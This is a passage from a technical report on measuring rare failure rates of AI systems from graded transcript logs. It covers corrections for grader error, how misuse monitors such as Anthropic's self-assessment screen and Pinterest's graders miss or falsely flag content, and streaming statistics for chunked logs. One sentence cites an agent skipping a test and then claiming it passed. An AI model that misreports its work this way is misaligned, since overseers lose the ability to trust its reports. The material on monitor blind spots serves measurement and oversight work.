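All three inputs contain sampling error. The delta method approximates their combined effect by asking how far a small error in each input moves the result. An error in q̂ moves p̂ by 1/(r − f) times its size, an error in r̂ by −p/(r − f) times, and an error in f̂ by −(1 − p)/(r − f) times. If the three errors are independent, squaring these factors and weighting them by the variances gives

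Var(p̂) ≈ [Var(q̂) + p²·Var(r̂) + (1 − p)²·Var(f̂)]/(r − f)².

When failures are rare, p² is tiny and (1 − p)² is almost 1, so errors in the recall hardly matter, while errors in the false positive rate get almost full weight. The table shows how much each input adds in the example.

| Input | Data behind the estimate | Standard error it adds, as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 1 million graded transcripts | 4.8% |
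| Measured rate | 1 billion graded transcripts | 0.15% |
| Recall | 100 known failures | 3.3% |
| False positive rate | 10,000 clean transcripts | 35% |
| False positive rate | 1 million clean transcripts | 3.5% |

A sample of 10,000 clean transcripts contains only about ten false positives, so it gives an imprecise estimate of the false positive rate f. With that sample and 100 known failures, grading a billion transcripts instead of a million reduces the total standard error from 35.6% to 35.3% of the true rate. The 95% interval for the true rate is still about 0.03% to 0.17%.

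Reducing the standard error due to f to 10% would take about 123,000 hand-checked clean transcripts. Hand-labelling 100,000 random transcripts would give the same precision without a grader, so this form of the correction saves no labour when the false positive rate is as high as the failure rate.

Reading the flagged transcripts takes much less work, because every false positive is among them. If v is the share of flagged transcripts that are real failures, the true rate equals q·v/r. In the example v is 47%, and a random sample of 500 flagged transcripts would measure it with a relative standard error of 5%. Including the error from a recall estimate based on 100 known failures brings the total to about 6%, instead of 35%. The recall estimate is then the weak point, because known failures are often found through an earlier classifier or a user complaint, and the grader may catch those more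 easily than other failures.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate in the validation set as in the log. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.05% of short transcripts and 0.55% of long ones, and one transcript in ten is long. The false positive rate for the whole log is 0.1%, but a validation set with equal numbers of short and long transcripts would give an estimate of 0.3% and a corrected failure rate of −0.12%. Dobi and colleagues avoid this at Pinterest by drawing the validation items with the same known probabilities as the main sample and weighting them the same way.

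### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the measured rate without estimating recall or the false positive rate. The analyst first grades the whole log, or a very large sample, and calculates the share flagged. People then label a random subset without regard to the grader's labels. For each item in that subset, the analyst subtracts the grader's label from the human label, then adds the average difference to the share flagged.

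In the example, the grader flags 0.19% of the log. In a random sample of 10,000 transcripts, it flags 19, while people find 10 failures. The average difference is (10 − 19)/10,000, or −0.09 percentage points, and adding this to the grader's rate gives a corrected rate of 0.10%. A bad grader widens the interval, but however bad it is, the estimate on average equals the rate people would find if they labelled the whole log.

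That protection depends on the subset being random. If the inclusion probabilities are unequal, the analyst needs to weight each difference by one over its inclusion probability. Rogan-Gladen is more flexible because an analyst can estimate recall from a separate collection of failures, but the grader's error rates must be the same in that collection as in the log.

The basic method can give a less precise estimate than the hand labels alone. With unlimited graded transcripts, the estimate's variance is the variance of the difference between the grader's label and the hand label, divided by the number of hand labels. If the grader raises about as many false alarms as there are failures, these differences vary more than the hand labels do. An extension called PPI++ multiplies the grader's labels by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. In the example, the best weight is about 0.47.

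The next table gives the standard error as a share of the true failure rate. The true rate is 0.1%, the grader's recall is 90%, and there are 10,000 random hand labels and unlimited graded transcripts. The figures are large-sample approximations, which are rough here because the hand labels include only about ten failures.

| Method | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
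| Hand labels only | 32% | 32% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 37% | 15% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 33% | 14% |
| PPI++ | 24% | 14% |

Cutting the grader's false positive rate tenfold reduces the standard error far more than choosing a better correction formula. All three corrections more than halve the standard error when the grader has the lower false positive rate. With the higher rate, even PPI++ is only as precise as about 17,000 hand labels.

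### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate, the recall and the false positive rate together. Their method chooses the values of p, r and f under which the observed labels are most probable. The hand-labelled set supplies four counts: flagged failures (a), missed failures (b), wrongly flagged harmless transcripts (c) and correctly passed ones (d). The set with only the grader's labels supplies the numbers flagged (A) and not flagged (B). The log-likelihood, the quantity to maximise, is

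a·log(pr) + b·log(p(1 − r)) + c·log((1 − p)f) + d·log((1 − p)(1 − f)) + A·log(q) + B·log(1 − q),

where q is again the measured rate, r·p + f·(1 − p).

With few hand labels, the best-fitting recall or false positive rate can be implausible. Constrained maximum likelihood therefore restricts both to intervals calculated from the hand labels. By default, these are 75% Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior. If the grader caught nine of ten failures and wrongly flagged ten of 9,990 harmless transcripts, the recall estimate would have to lie between about 71% and 94%, and the false positive rate estimate between about 0.07% and 0.15%.

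The restriction reduces variance but can add bias. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the analyst fixes recall and the false positive rate at single values. If those values are wrong, adding data does not remove the bias. The constrained method can therefore be more accurate with few labels, but the unconstrained method is more accurate with enough of them. The false positive rate again matters most for rare failures. At a true rate of 0.1%, an error in the false positive rate causes 999 times as much bias as an equal error in recall. The analysis does not cover the intervals used in practice, which come from the same hand labels as the estimate.

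In one of their experiments comparing the methods, Shen and colleagues estimated how often the language model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, with Llama-3.3-70B as the grader. The constrained method's mean squared error (its squared bias plus its variance) was about 9% lower than that of the best unstratified alternatives, including PPI++. A version that fits separate error rates for different levels of grader confidence cut the error by more than 30% when hand labels were scarce. Mean squared error usually falls in proportion to the number of labels, so these reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more hand labels. Shen and colleagues left Rogan-Gladen out of their main charts as one of the simpler baselines. They also cite a 2026 result by Chen and colleagues that PPI++ and unconstrained maximum likelihood have the same variance in large samples.

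PPI++ with a random hand-labelled subset is the safer choice for a published safety figure, because its validity doesn't depend on a model of the grader's errors. The constrained method is more useful for internal comparisons with a few hundred hand labels, where a small bias does less harm than a very wide interval.

All these methods treat the hand labels as correct, but human reviewers also raise false alarms. Dobi and colleagues compared graders with a single trained reviewer on items that policy experts had already labelled. In one policy area, some graders had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points below the reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the clean items. If 10,000 random transcripts contained ten real failures, reviewers who wrongly flagged even 1% of the clean transcripts would also report about 100 false ones. A second reader therefore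 needs to confirm every failure found by hand. Pinterest validates its grader against the majority vote of three people.

### When Pinterest corrects its rates

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, because the Rogan-Gladen correction adds variance. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the grader's rate and the human one approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect.

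The first condition limits false positives to about 10% of all flags. At that limit, a grader with 90% recall misses about as many failures as it falsely flags, so the errors cancel and the measured rate is about right. With 50% recall, the measured rate would be about 44% too low, so the second condition is needed to catch a grader that misses too many failures.

Because false positives push rare rates upwards, Pinterest is suspicious of sudden increases. When an alert goes off, the team relabels the same sampled items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to policy experts. If the grader is at fault, the team re-estimates the grader's error rates, applies the correction and recalculates the affected days. The experts typically find that false positives are borderline content rather than plainly harmless images. An inflated rate may therefore still reflect a worse experience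 for users, but it no longer measures violations of the written policy.

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates rates in A/B tests, which show different versions of the product to different groups of users, without labelling a new sample for every group. A fast classifier gives each item a score between 0 and 1, and the team divides the scores into buckets (ten in one published test). Pinterest's daily labelled sample shows what share of views in each bucket goes to the content being measured. For each test group, the system multiplies each bucket's share by the fraction of the group's views that fall in that bucket, then adds up the results.

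Suppose 90% of a group's views fall in a low-score bucket where 0.1% of the content violates a policy, 9% fall in a middle bucket where 5% violates it, and 1% fall in a high bucket where 60% violates it. The estimated rate is 0.09% + 0.45% + 0.6%, or 1.14%. If a product change moves half of the high-bucket views to the low bucket, the estimate falls to 0.84% without any new labels.

In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct AI labelling 92% of the time. The direct estimate has its own sampling error, so a figure slightly below 95% is unsurprising. The method's estimates of differences between groups were less accurate. In a test that filtered out high-scoring items in two categories, the method estimated reductions of 1.03 and 0.49 percentage points, about 50% more than the 0.70 and 0.31 from direct labelling. This may be because the filter selected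 items by the same score that the method used to estimate the filter's effect. The method assumes that items with equal scores are equally likely to violate the policy in every group, and a filter on the score can break that assumption.

Xu and colleagues treat the AI labels as correct, so the score method inherits any false positives in them. A developer could use the method on deployment logs to compare products or groups of users at low cost. Comparing a new AI model with an older one this way is riskier, because the new model may fail in ways the classifier scores as harmless.

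### Failures lost in screening

Running the grader on every transcript can cost too much, so developers often screen the log with a cheaper classifier first and grade only what it flags. A failure then counts only if both stages catch it. If the screen catches 78% of failures and the grader catches 90% of those, the combined recall is about 70%.

A random sample of the discarded transcripts can reveal failures that the screen missed. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the screen has a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 1%. About one in 4,500 discarded transcripts is then a failure, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about two. Even if the sample contained none, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate among discarded transcripts. That is more than a third of the rate of failures the screen caught, which is 0.078% of all transcripts.

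Anthropic screened a very large log after finding that contractors had used its models without the filters against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 checked every human turn from the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

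Reading flagged transcripts shows how many of the flags were false, but not how many harmful chats the screen missed. If it missed one harmful chat in every million chats, the log would contain 133 missed chats. Ruling out a rate that high would require reading about three million random unflagged chats and finding no harmful ones. Checking the screen against the red-teaming chats requires less reading. If Anthropic knows which of those chats contained a dangerous request, the share of them that the screen flagged estimates its recall, but only for the kinds of request that the testers thought of.

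### Anthropic's self-assessment system

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that Anthropic uses on ordinary traffic. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and its computations are still in memory. The increase is under 2%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

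On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose the 78% and 1% rates also held when measured against correct labels, and one conversation in 1,000 was harmful. In a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. The measured rate would be 1.08%, almost 11 times the true rate, and only 7% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. If harmful conversations became half as common, the measured rate would fall by less than 4%.

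These error rates are much less of a problem for Anthropic, whose purpose is to find misuse rather than measure how common it is. Business Today reported that the system has run since June and flags conversations for further investigation but doesn't block them. Each night it groups the flags by organisation, according to 凤凰网, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. An account that triggers many flags stands out even if most isolated flags on other accounts are false.

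The system could also serve as the first stage of a measurement. In the example, it would pass on only about 1 conversation in 93, so a much more expensive grader could check them all. A random sample of the remaining conversations would still be necessary, because they would include about 22% of the harmful ones.

The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so recall for truly harmful conversations could be lower or higher. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches 78% of those. The true recall of self-assessment is 62% if it catches none of the harmful conversations that the stronger classifier misses, and 82% if it catches all of them. The 1% false positive rate has the same problem, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues report that the system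 has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so some apparent false positives may well be correct.

Self-assessment may also share blind spots with other Claude models. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained the system on examples written by Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. This could pass on that model's mistakes, which a comparison with a similar classifier would not reveal. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends validating AI graders against human experts.

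Self-assessment flags, like OpenAI's figures on users in distress, record what users wrote rather than failures by the model. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would have to count only the conversations in which Claude helped and check how accurately the system reports its own refusals.

### Different graders and old logs

Two graders with the same instructions can give very different rates. Dobi and colleagues tested several models as graders in two policy areas. The table shows how many percentage points each model's recall and false positive rate were above or below those of a single human reviewer.

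| Grader | Recall, area A | False positives, area A | Recall, area B | False positives, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three AI labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Replacing Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in area A would raise recall by 18 points and the false positive rate by 6 points. On ordinary traffic, that increase in false positives would add about 6,000 false flags per 100,000 items, which would far outnumber any rare violations. Error rates on one policy don't carry over to another. Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged fewer items than the human reviewer in area A and more in area B, though Pinterest had tuned the model's instructions to reduce false positives only in area A. A majority vote removes mistakes found in only one of the three labels,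 but not mistakes common to all three.

A grader's error rates can also differ between languages. If its false positive rate is 0.1% in English and 0.3% in another language, the same true rate of 0.1% appears as 0.19% in English and 0.39% in the other language. To compare languages, an analyst needs hand labels in each one, because an average correction for the whole log would leave a false difference between them.

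With self-assessment, each new Claude model is also a new grader. 凤凰网 reports that in Anthropic's tests of four model sizes, recall ranged from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, at the same 1% false positive rate. If 0.1% of conversations were harmful for both models, the measured rates would be 1.02% and 1.10%. These rates are close because most of the flagged conversations would be false positives. If we corrected the smallest model's rate for false positives but used the largest model's recall, we would estimate 0.016%, about a sixth of the true rate.

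An update to a single grader can create a trend in the same way. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.1%, and a new version of the grader cuts the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.05% with no change in recall. The measured rate falls from 0.19% to 0.14%, a 26% drop, even though safety has not improved.

To avoid this, the developer can regrade a random sample of old transcripts with the new version. If the old version flagged 190 of 100,000 transcripts and the new one flags 140 of the same 100,000, the difference comes from the grader. The developer can then compare the 140 with the new version's count for the current month. The developer needs to keep the old transcripts, or at least a random sample of them, because a stored count of flags can't be regraded.

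Pinterest records which versions of the model, instructions and policy produced each label, and periodically relabels old samples to keep rates comparable. It keeps the grader's version fixed where it can and tests every update on expert-labelled items. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI similarly fixed the grader instructions when they forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates before release, and ran the same graders on real traffic afterwards.

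An unchanged grader can become less accurate when the transcripts change. If a new model discusses dangerous subjects in more detail while still refusing to help, the grader may raise more false alarms, and the measured failure rate will rise even though the model fails no more often. Regrading old transcripts would not reveal this, because the old model wrote them. The developer would need to hand-label a random sample of the new model's transcripts.

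## Which statistics can be computed exactly in chunks or in one pass?

A log of billions of transcripts doesn't fit into one computer's memory, and new transcripts arrive while the analysis is running. Companies therefore divide the log into chunks, such as one hour, one file or one machine's share, and process many of them at the same time. They can also treat the log as a stream, which a program reads once, record by record. Either way, the program keeps just a small summary of what it has read, and only some statistics can be computed exactly from that summary.

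*The SpaceSaving± Family of Algorithms for Data Streams with Bounded Deletions* (2023) defines summaries as mergeable if two of them, made from two sets of records, combine into one that is no larger and no less accurate than a summary made from all the records at once. *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles* (2020) also requires the guarantee to hold after any sequence of merges, even if nobody knows the total number of records in advance. This stronger property matters in practice because chunks on a large cluster finish in a different order each time.

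*Data Cube* (Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 1997) divides aggregate functions, which turn many values into one, into three classes, including distributive and algebraic functions. A distributive function can be computed from its results on each chunk. For example, the largest value in the log is the largest of the chunk maxima, and the number of failures is the sum of the chunk counts. An algebraic function needs a fixed number of stored values per chunk. The average is algebraic because it can be calculated from each chunk's sum and count.

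A holistic function, such as the median, cannot be computed exactly from a fixed number of stored values per chunk. Suppose the transcripts in one chunk have 1, 2 and 9 turns and those in another have 3, 4 and 5. The chunk medians are 2 and 4, and the overall median is 3.5. If the 9 were a 3, the chunk medians would be the same but the overall median would be 3.

A failure rate is algebraic, so each chunk can store its number of failures K and its number of units N, and the analyst sums each across chunks before dividing. If a chunk stores only the rate K/N, its rate can't be merged exactly with the others because N is missing. Rates from weighted samples work the same way, with a sum of weighted failures in place of K. The two totals can also come from different sources. Dobi and colleagues count Pinterest's views exactly from its logs where they can, and use the labelled sample only to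 estimate how many of those views were of violating content.

Counts stored as whole numbers give the same total in any order. Sums of decimal weights can differ in the last digits, because the computer rounds after each addition. The difference is harmless, but it will cause a test that checks for identical totals from two runs to fail.

If each chunk keeps K and N for every combination of product, country and day, the analyst can later add them up for any broader group, as long as each smaller group fits entirely inside a larger one. Gray and colleagues point out that days nest in weeks but weeks don't nest in months, so a developer who stores only weekly totals can't produce an exact monthly rate.

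### Means, variances and covariances

For a yes-or-no label, the variance p(1 − p) follows from K and N. Quantities that take many values, such as turns per transcript or failures per user, need a variance of their own. The textbook shortcut stores the count n, the sum Σx and the sum of squares Σx², and calculates

variance = [Σx² − (Σx)²/n]/(n − 1).

All three totals merge by addition. For small whole numbers, such as turns per transcript, the method is exact if the program stores the totals as integers.

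The one-pass variance formula, (Σx² − (Σx)²/n)/(n − 1), fails when the values are large and close together. Suppose an agent makes three tool calls in September 2026, and the log records their times in milliseconds since 1970 as 1,790,000,000,004, 1,790,000,000,007 and 1,790,000,000,013. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 42, so the variance is 21. But Σx² and (Σx)²/n are both about 9.6 × 10²⁴, and standard double-precision numbers of that size are about a billion apart. The computed difference between the two terms, which should be 42, is therefore either zero or at least a billion in size, and it can be negative.

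The statistician B. P. Welford published a better method in 1962. It keeps a running mean x̄ and a running sum of squared deviations S. When the nth value x arrives, the program calculates

x̄_new = x̄_old + (x − x̄_old)/n
S_new = S_old + (x − x̄_old)(x − x̄_new).

The variance is S/(n − 1). For transcripts with 2, 4 and 6 turns, the mean goes from 2 to 3 to 4 and S goes from 0 to 2 to 8, so the variance is 8/2 = 4. The method works with differences from the mean, so it never subtracts two huge, nearly equal numbers, and it gives exactly 42 for the three tool calls.

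Chan, Golub and LeVeque later gave the formula for merging two chunks A and B. With δ = x̄_B − x̄_A and n = n_A + n_B, it is

x̄ = x̄_A + δ·n_B/n
S = S_A + S_B + δ²·n_A·n_B/n.

For example, chunk A has three transcripts, with 2, 4 and 6 turns, and chunk B has two, with 10 and 14 turns. Chunk A has a mean of 4 and chunk B a mean of 12, so the difference δ is 8. Each chunk has an S (sum of squared deviations from its mean) of 8. The merged mean is 4 + 8 × 2/5 = 7.2, and the merged S is 8 + 8 + 64 × 6/5 = 92.8. Computing from all five transcripts at once gives the same numbers. The merged variance is 92.8/4 = 23.2, while the separate chunks have variances of 4 and 8. The merged variance is larger because most of the variation lies between the chunks, which the δ² term accounts for.

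A failure rate per turn also needs a covariance if the analyst sampled whole transcripts, because both the number of failures y and the number of turns x then vary from one sampled transcript to the next. The sum of cross-products C merges by almost the same formula:

C = C_A + C_B + δ_x·δ_y·n_A·n_B/n.

Dividing C by n − 1 gives the covariance s_xy. The variance of the rate R = Σy/Σx is then approximately

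[s_y² − 2R·s_xy + R²·s_x²]/(n·x̄²).

Each chunk has to store six numbers for this: the count, two means, two sums of squared deviations and C.

Suppose the five transcripts contain 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 failures. The rate is 4 failures in 36 turns, or 11.1%. C is 2 in each chunk and 15.2 after the merge, and the formula gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Without the covariance term, the standard error would be 6.2 points, because the formula would not account for longer transcripts containing more failures. Five transcripts are far too few for a real estimate. The covariance term is small when failures are rare and scattered, and it matters more when the sampled units are days or large customers, each with many failures.

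### Counting distinct users

Daily counts of affected users can't be added together, because the same person can experience failures on several days. With 1,000 affected users a day, the weekly number can be anything from 1,000 to 7,000. An exact count requires a list of the affected users from each day, and the list has no fixed size limit.

HyperLogLog, which Flajolet and colleagues published in 2007, estimates the number of distinct users from a fixed-size summary. It hashes each user ID into a random-looking string of bits, and the same ID always produces the same string. About one string in 1,024 begins with ten zeros, so if the longest run of leading zeros in a chunk is ten, the chunk probably contains about a thousand distinct users, however many messages each sent.

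A single run of zeros would give a very noisy estimate. HyperLogLog therefore uses the first few bits of each user's string to assign the user to one of m registers. For each user in register j, the program finds the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits, and the register stores the largest of these positions, M_j. The estimate is α·m²/Σ2^(−M_j), where α is about 0.72 for large m. Its relative standard error is about 1.04/√m. With 16,384 registers, the summary takes 12 kilobytes and the estimate has a relative standard error of 0.8%. To merge two days' summaries, the program keeps the larger of the two values for each register. The result is identical to the summary of both days processed together, so merging adds no error.

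For rare failures, a list of every affected user is often small enough to keep. For example, OpenAI's estimate on suicidal planning or intent implies 1.2 million people a week. Their hashed IDs, at 8 bytes each, would take up about 10 megabytes, compared with 6.4 gigabytes for all 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. A developer can therefore count affected users exactly and use HyperLogLog only to estimate the total number of users.

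Neither method works on a small random sample of transcripts. In a 1% sample, a user with one affected transcript has a 1% chance of appearing, while a user with ten has a chance of almost 10%, so no single factor scales the count of affected users up to the whole log. Dobi and colleagues discuss this problem for "user reach", the share of daily users who saw at least one violation. They suggest sampling users first and then views within each user, but leave the full method to future work.

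### Medians and other quantiles

Gray and colleagues expected people to approximate holistic functions instead of computing them exactly, and large systems usually do approximate quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the records lies, such as the median or the 99th percentile of the cost of an agent run.

Quantiles can sometimes be computed exactly in chunks. For example, turns per transcript are whole numbers, so we can count the transcripts of each length in each chunk, then add the counts across chunks to get every quantile. This stops being practical when the values are decimals or have a very wide range.

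The KLL sketch, named after Karnin, Lang and Liberty, keeps a small selection of the values in a series of buffers. When a buffer is full, the program sorts it, keeps every second value and moves these to the next buffer, where each one counts for twice as many records. A coin toss decides whether it keeps the odd or the even positions, so that the errors tend to cancel. The method is proven to return a value whose rank is wrong by at most a share ε of all records, with a chosen high probability. *Optimal quantile estimation* (2024) notes that the most compact version of KLL isn't fully mergeable. This matters for chunked logs because the fully mergeable version needs more space.

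Another popular method, the t-digest, groups nearby values into clusters and makes the clusters smaller towards both ends of the range. It is often very accurate for extreme quantiles, but it has no proven worst-case error bound, so KLL is better for figures that outsiders may have to rely on.

KLL's bound is weak for extreme quantiles. With a million runs and an ε of 1%, the rank can be off by 10,000, so the estimate of the 99.9th percentile could be anything from the 98.9th percentile to the maximum. The sketch in *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles*, now known as ReqSketch, has an error bound proportional to the distance from one end of the ranking. The 99.9th percentile is 1,000 runs from the top, so a relative error of 1% means about 10 ranks. *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability* (2026) calls ReqSketch the state of the art among fully mergeable relative-error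 sketches. A newer algorithm needs less space in theory, but the paper reports no known implementation.

### A random sample in one pass

A developer often has to start drawing the random sample for the grader before anyone knows how many transcripts the day will bring. Vitter (1985), in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir*, describes a method called Algorithm R, which he credits to Alan Waterman. To draw m transcripts, the program

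1. puts the first m transcripts into a list, the reservoir;
2. admits each later transcript, number t + 1, with probability m/(t + 1);
3. removes one of the m transcripts already in the reservoir, chosen at random, whenever it admits a new one.

Every transcript has the same chance of ending up in the sample. The first m transcripts all enter the reservoir, so at t = m each is there with probability m/t = 1. Now suppose that after t transcripts each one is in the reservoir with probability m/t. Transcript t + 1 enters with probability m/(t + 1), and it replaces a particular transcript in the reservoir with probability m/(t + 1) × 1/m = 1/(t + 1). A transcript in the reservoir therefore stays with probability t/(t + 1), so each earlier transcript is now there with probability m/t × t/(t + 1) = m/(t + 1), the same as transcript t + 1. The same argument applies at every later step.

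Vitter's formula implies that, when m transcripts are sampled from N, about m(1 + ln(N/m)) transcripts enter the reservoir at some point. For a sample of 100,000 from a billion, this is about 1.02 million. The developer should therefore run the grader after the pass ends, because grading each transcript on entry would mean grading about ten times as many.

Reservoirs from different chunks are easiest to merge if the program uses random keys. It gives each transcript a key, which is a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps the m transcripts with the smallest keys. This also produces a uniform sample. To merge the chunks, the program pools their reservoirs and again keeps the m transcripts with the smallest keys. *Communication-Efficient (Weighted) Reservoir Sampling from Fully Distributed Data Streams* (Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders, 2019) describes a system that uses such keys and tests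 it on up to 256 machines. Very unequal chunks give some machines more work, but the sample is still uniform.

If the chunks kept no keys, the merge has to account for their sizes. Suppose chunk A has nine million transcripts and chunk B has one million, each with a reservoir of 1,000. Pooling the two reservoirs would make B half of the sample, although it is a tenth of the log. Instead, the program first draws the number of transcripts to take from A using the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many of A's transcripts a random sample of 1,000 from all ten million would contain. This number is usually between about 880 and 920. The program then picks that many transcripts at random from A's reservoir and the rest from B's.

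*Simple, Optimal Algorithms for Random Sampling Without Replacement* (Ting, 2021) keeps more of the data by reconstructing the missing keys. For a chunk of n transcripts with a reservoir of k, the method draws the smallest key outside the reservoir, T, from a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. In the example, T_A is about 0.00011 and T_B is about 0.001. Only keys below the smaller of these are comparable across both chunks, so the merged sample keeps all 1,000 transcripts from A and each one from B with probability T_A/T_B, or about 111 from B. The formula printed in the paper inverts this ratio, so a program that followed it would keep about 111 transcripts from A and all 1,000 from B.

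### A reservoir with unequal weights

Designs that sample suspicious transcripts more heavily need a weighted reservoir. The method of Efraimidis and Spirakis draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each transcript, computes the key u^(1/w), where w is the transcript's weight, and keeps the m transcripts with the largest keys. A larger weight brings the key closer to 1.

*Weighted Sampling Without Replacement from Data Streams* (2015) warns that rounding makes these keys less accurate. With a weight of 0.001, the exponent is 1,000, and every u below about 0.47 gives a key too small for a double-precision number. Those keys become zero, so nearly half of the transcripts with that weight would be tied. Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders recommend using the key −ln(u)/w instead and keeping the transcripts with the m smallest keys. This ranks transcripts in the same order but keeps the numbers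 in a manageable range. Pinterest's daily system uses this form.

The weights determine the chance of selection in each round, not the chance of being in the final sample. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (Efraimidis, 2010) gives an example with four items of weights 1, 1, 1 and 2 and a sample of two. Each light item has a 0.433 probability of being in the sample and the heavy one has 0.7, whereas probabilities proportional to weight would be 0.4 and 0.8. If the heavy item were a failure, an analyst who divided by 0.8 instead of 0.7 would count it, on average, as 0.875 of a failure.

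Pinterest solves this problem by storing τ, the largest key in the sample. A transcript's key, −ln(u)/w, is below τ with probability 1 − e^(−wτ), which Dobi and colleagues use as the approximate inclusion probability. If τ is 0.001, this probability is 0.1% for a transcript of weight 1 and 9.5% for one of weight 100, which is close to proportional to weight. For a weight of 1,000 it is 63%, whereas a proportional probability would be 100%.

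Weighted reservoirs with keys merge the same way as uniform ones, by keeping the m smallest keys overall. The analyst then has to use the τ of the merged sample, because the τ of a single chunk is larger and would overstate the inclusion probabilities and understate the failure rate.

### When chunks overlap or change

Exact merging requires that every record belong to a group and that no two groups overlap, a condition that *A Cube Algebra with Comparative Operations* (2022) sets out for distributive functions. Real logs violate this condition in several ways.

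A conversation that runs past midnight can be split across two daily chunks. A count of transcripts then includes it twice, and the grader may miss a failure that is visible only in the whole conversation, such as an agent skipping a test before midnight and later claiming that it passed. Assigning chunks by a hash of the conversation ID prevents this by keeping all turns of a conversation in the same chunk. For a rate per user, the hash should use the user ID. If the chunks have to follow the calendar, the developer can assign each conversation to the day it began and grade it only after a fixed period without new messages.

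Retried jobs can count a chunk twice. A machine may add its chunk's totals to the overall result and crash before confirming that it has finished, so the system runs the job again. Suppose nine chunks of a million transcripts have 100 failures each and a tenth has 1,000. The true rate is 19 per 100,000, but it rises to about 26 if the tenth chunk is counted twice. Chunks full of long agent runs are more likely to time out, so the duplicated chunks may well have unusual failure rates. To prevent double counting, each job should save its totals under the chunk's ID, overwriting any earlier version, and a final step should add up the saved totals. If the log itself contains copies of a transcript, the program has to remove them by transcript ID before counting. In a uniform sample, computing the random key from a hash of the ID makes copies easy to spot, because they have the same key.

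Some records arrive late, for example because a customer's server uploads its logs once a week. Suppose 2% of a day's transcripts are late and fail at a rate of 100 per 100,000, while the rest fail at 10 per 100,000. The first published rate will be 10 per 100,000 and the final one 11.8. The remedy is to file each record under the time of its conversation, merge late records into that day's summary, and mark the rate as provisional until a stated cut-off date.

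Labels can change after publication, when a grader turns out to have been wrong or a policy expert overrules it. Counts and sums are easy to revise, because the program can subtract the old value and add the new one. Gray and colleagues found that some other distributive functions are harder to revise. A maximum is easy to update when a record is added, but if the largest record is removed, the program has to go through the data again to find the next largest. HyperLogLog has the same problem, because each register stores a maximum.

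| Summary | Effect of a duplicate record | Removing or revising a record |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and sums | Counts twice | Subtract the old value |
| Mean, variance, covariance | Counts twice | Run the update backwards |
| Maximum | None | Recompute the chunk if the record was the maximum |
| HyperLogLog | None | Rebuild the chunk |
| KLL | Counts twice | Rebuild the chunk |
| Uniform reservoir with hashed keys | Copies have the same key | Drop a deleted record, or change its label |

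Rebuilding is possible only if the developer has kept the individual labels, as Pinterest does for every daily run. Neither a revised label nor a newer risk score changes an item's inclusion probability, so the recalculation has to use the weight from the original draw.

Reservoir sampling is harder when users can delete conversations. Deleting a sampled conversation leaves the sample uniform but smaller, and filling the gap with the next new conversation would favour new ones. Gemulla, Lehner and Haas (2007), in *Maintaining bounded-size sample synopses of evolving datasets*, solve this with "random pairing", in which each new record makes up for one earlier deletion. If three of ten deleted conversations had been in the sample, the next new one enters with probability 3/10. The method works best when the size of the log stays roughly constant.

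Errors in such sampling schemes are easy to overlook. Gemulla and Haas later reported that several published methods for drawing samples of limited size, including some of their own, didn't produce exactly uniform samples. They describe workarounds that add negligible overhead and simple statistical tests for new algorithms. A developer can run a similar test by drawing thousands of samples from a small artificial log and checking that every record appears about equally often.

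## Which estimates go wrong when chunk results are averaged?

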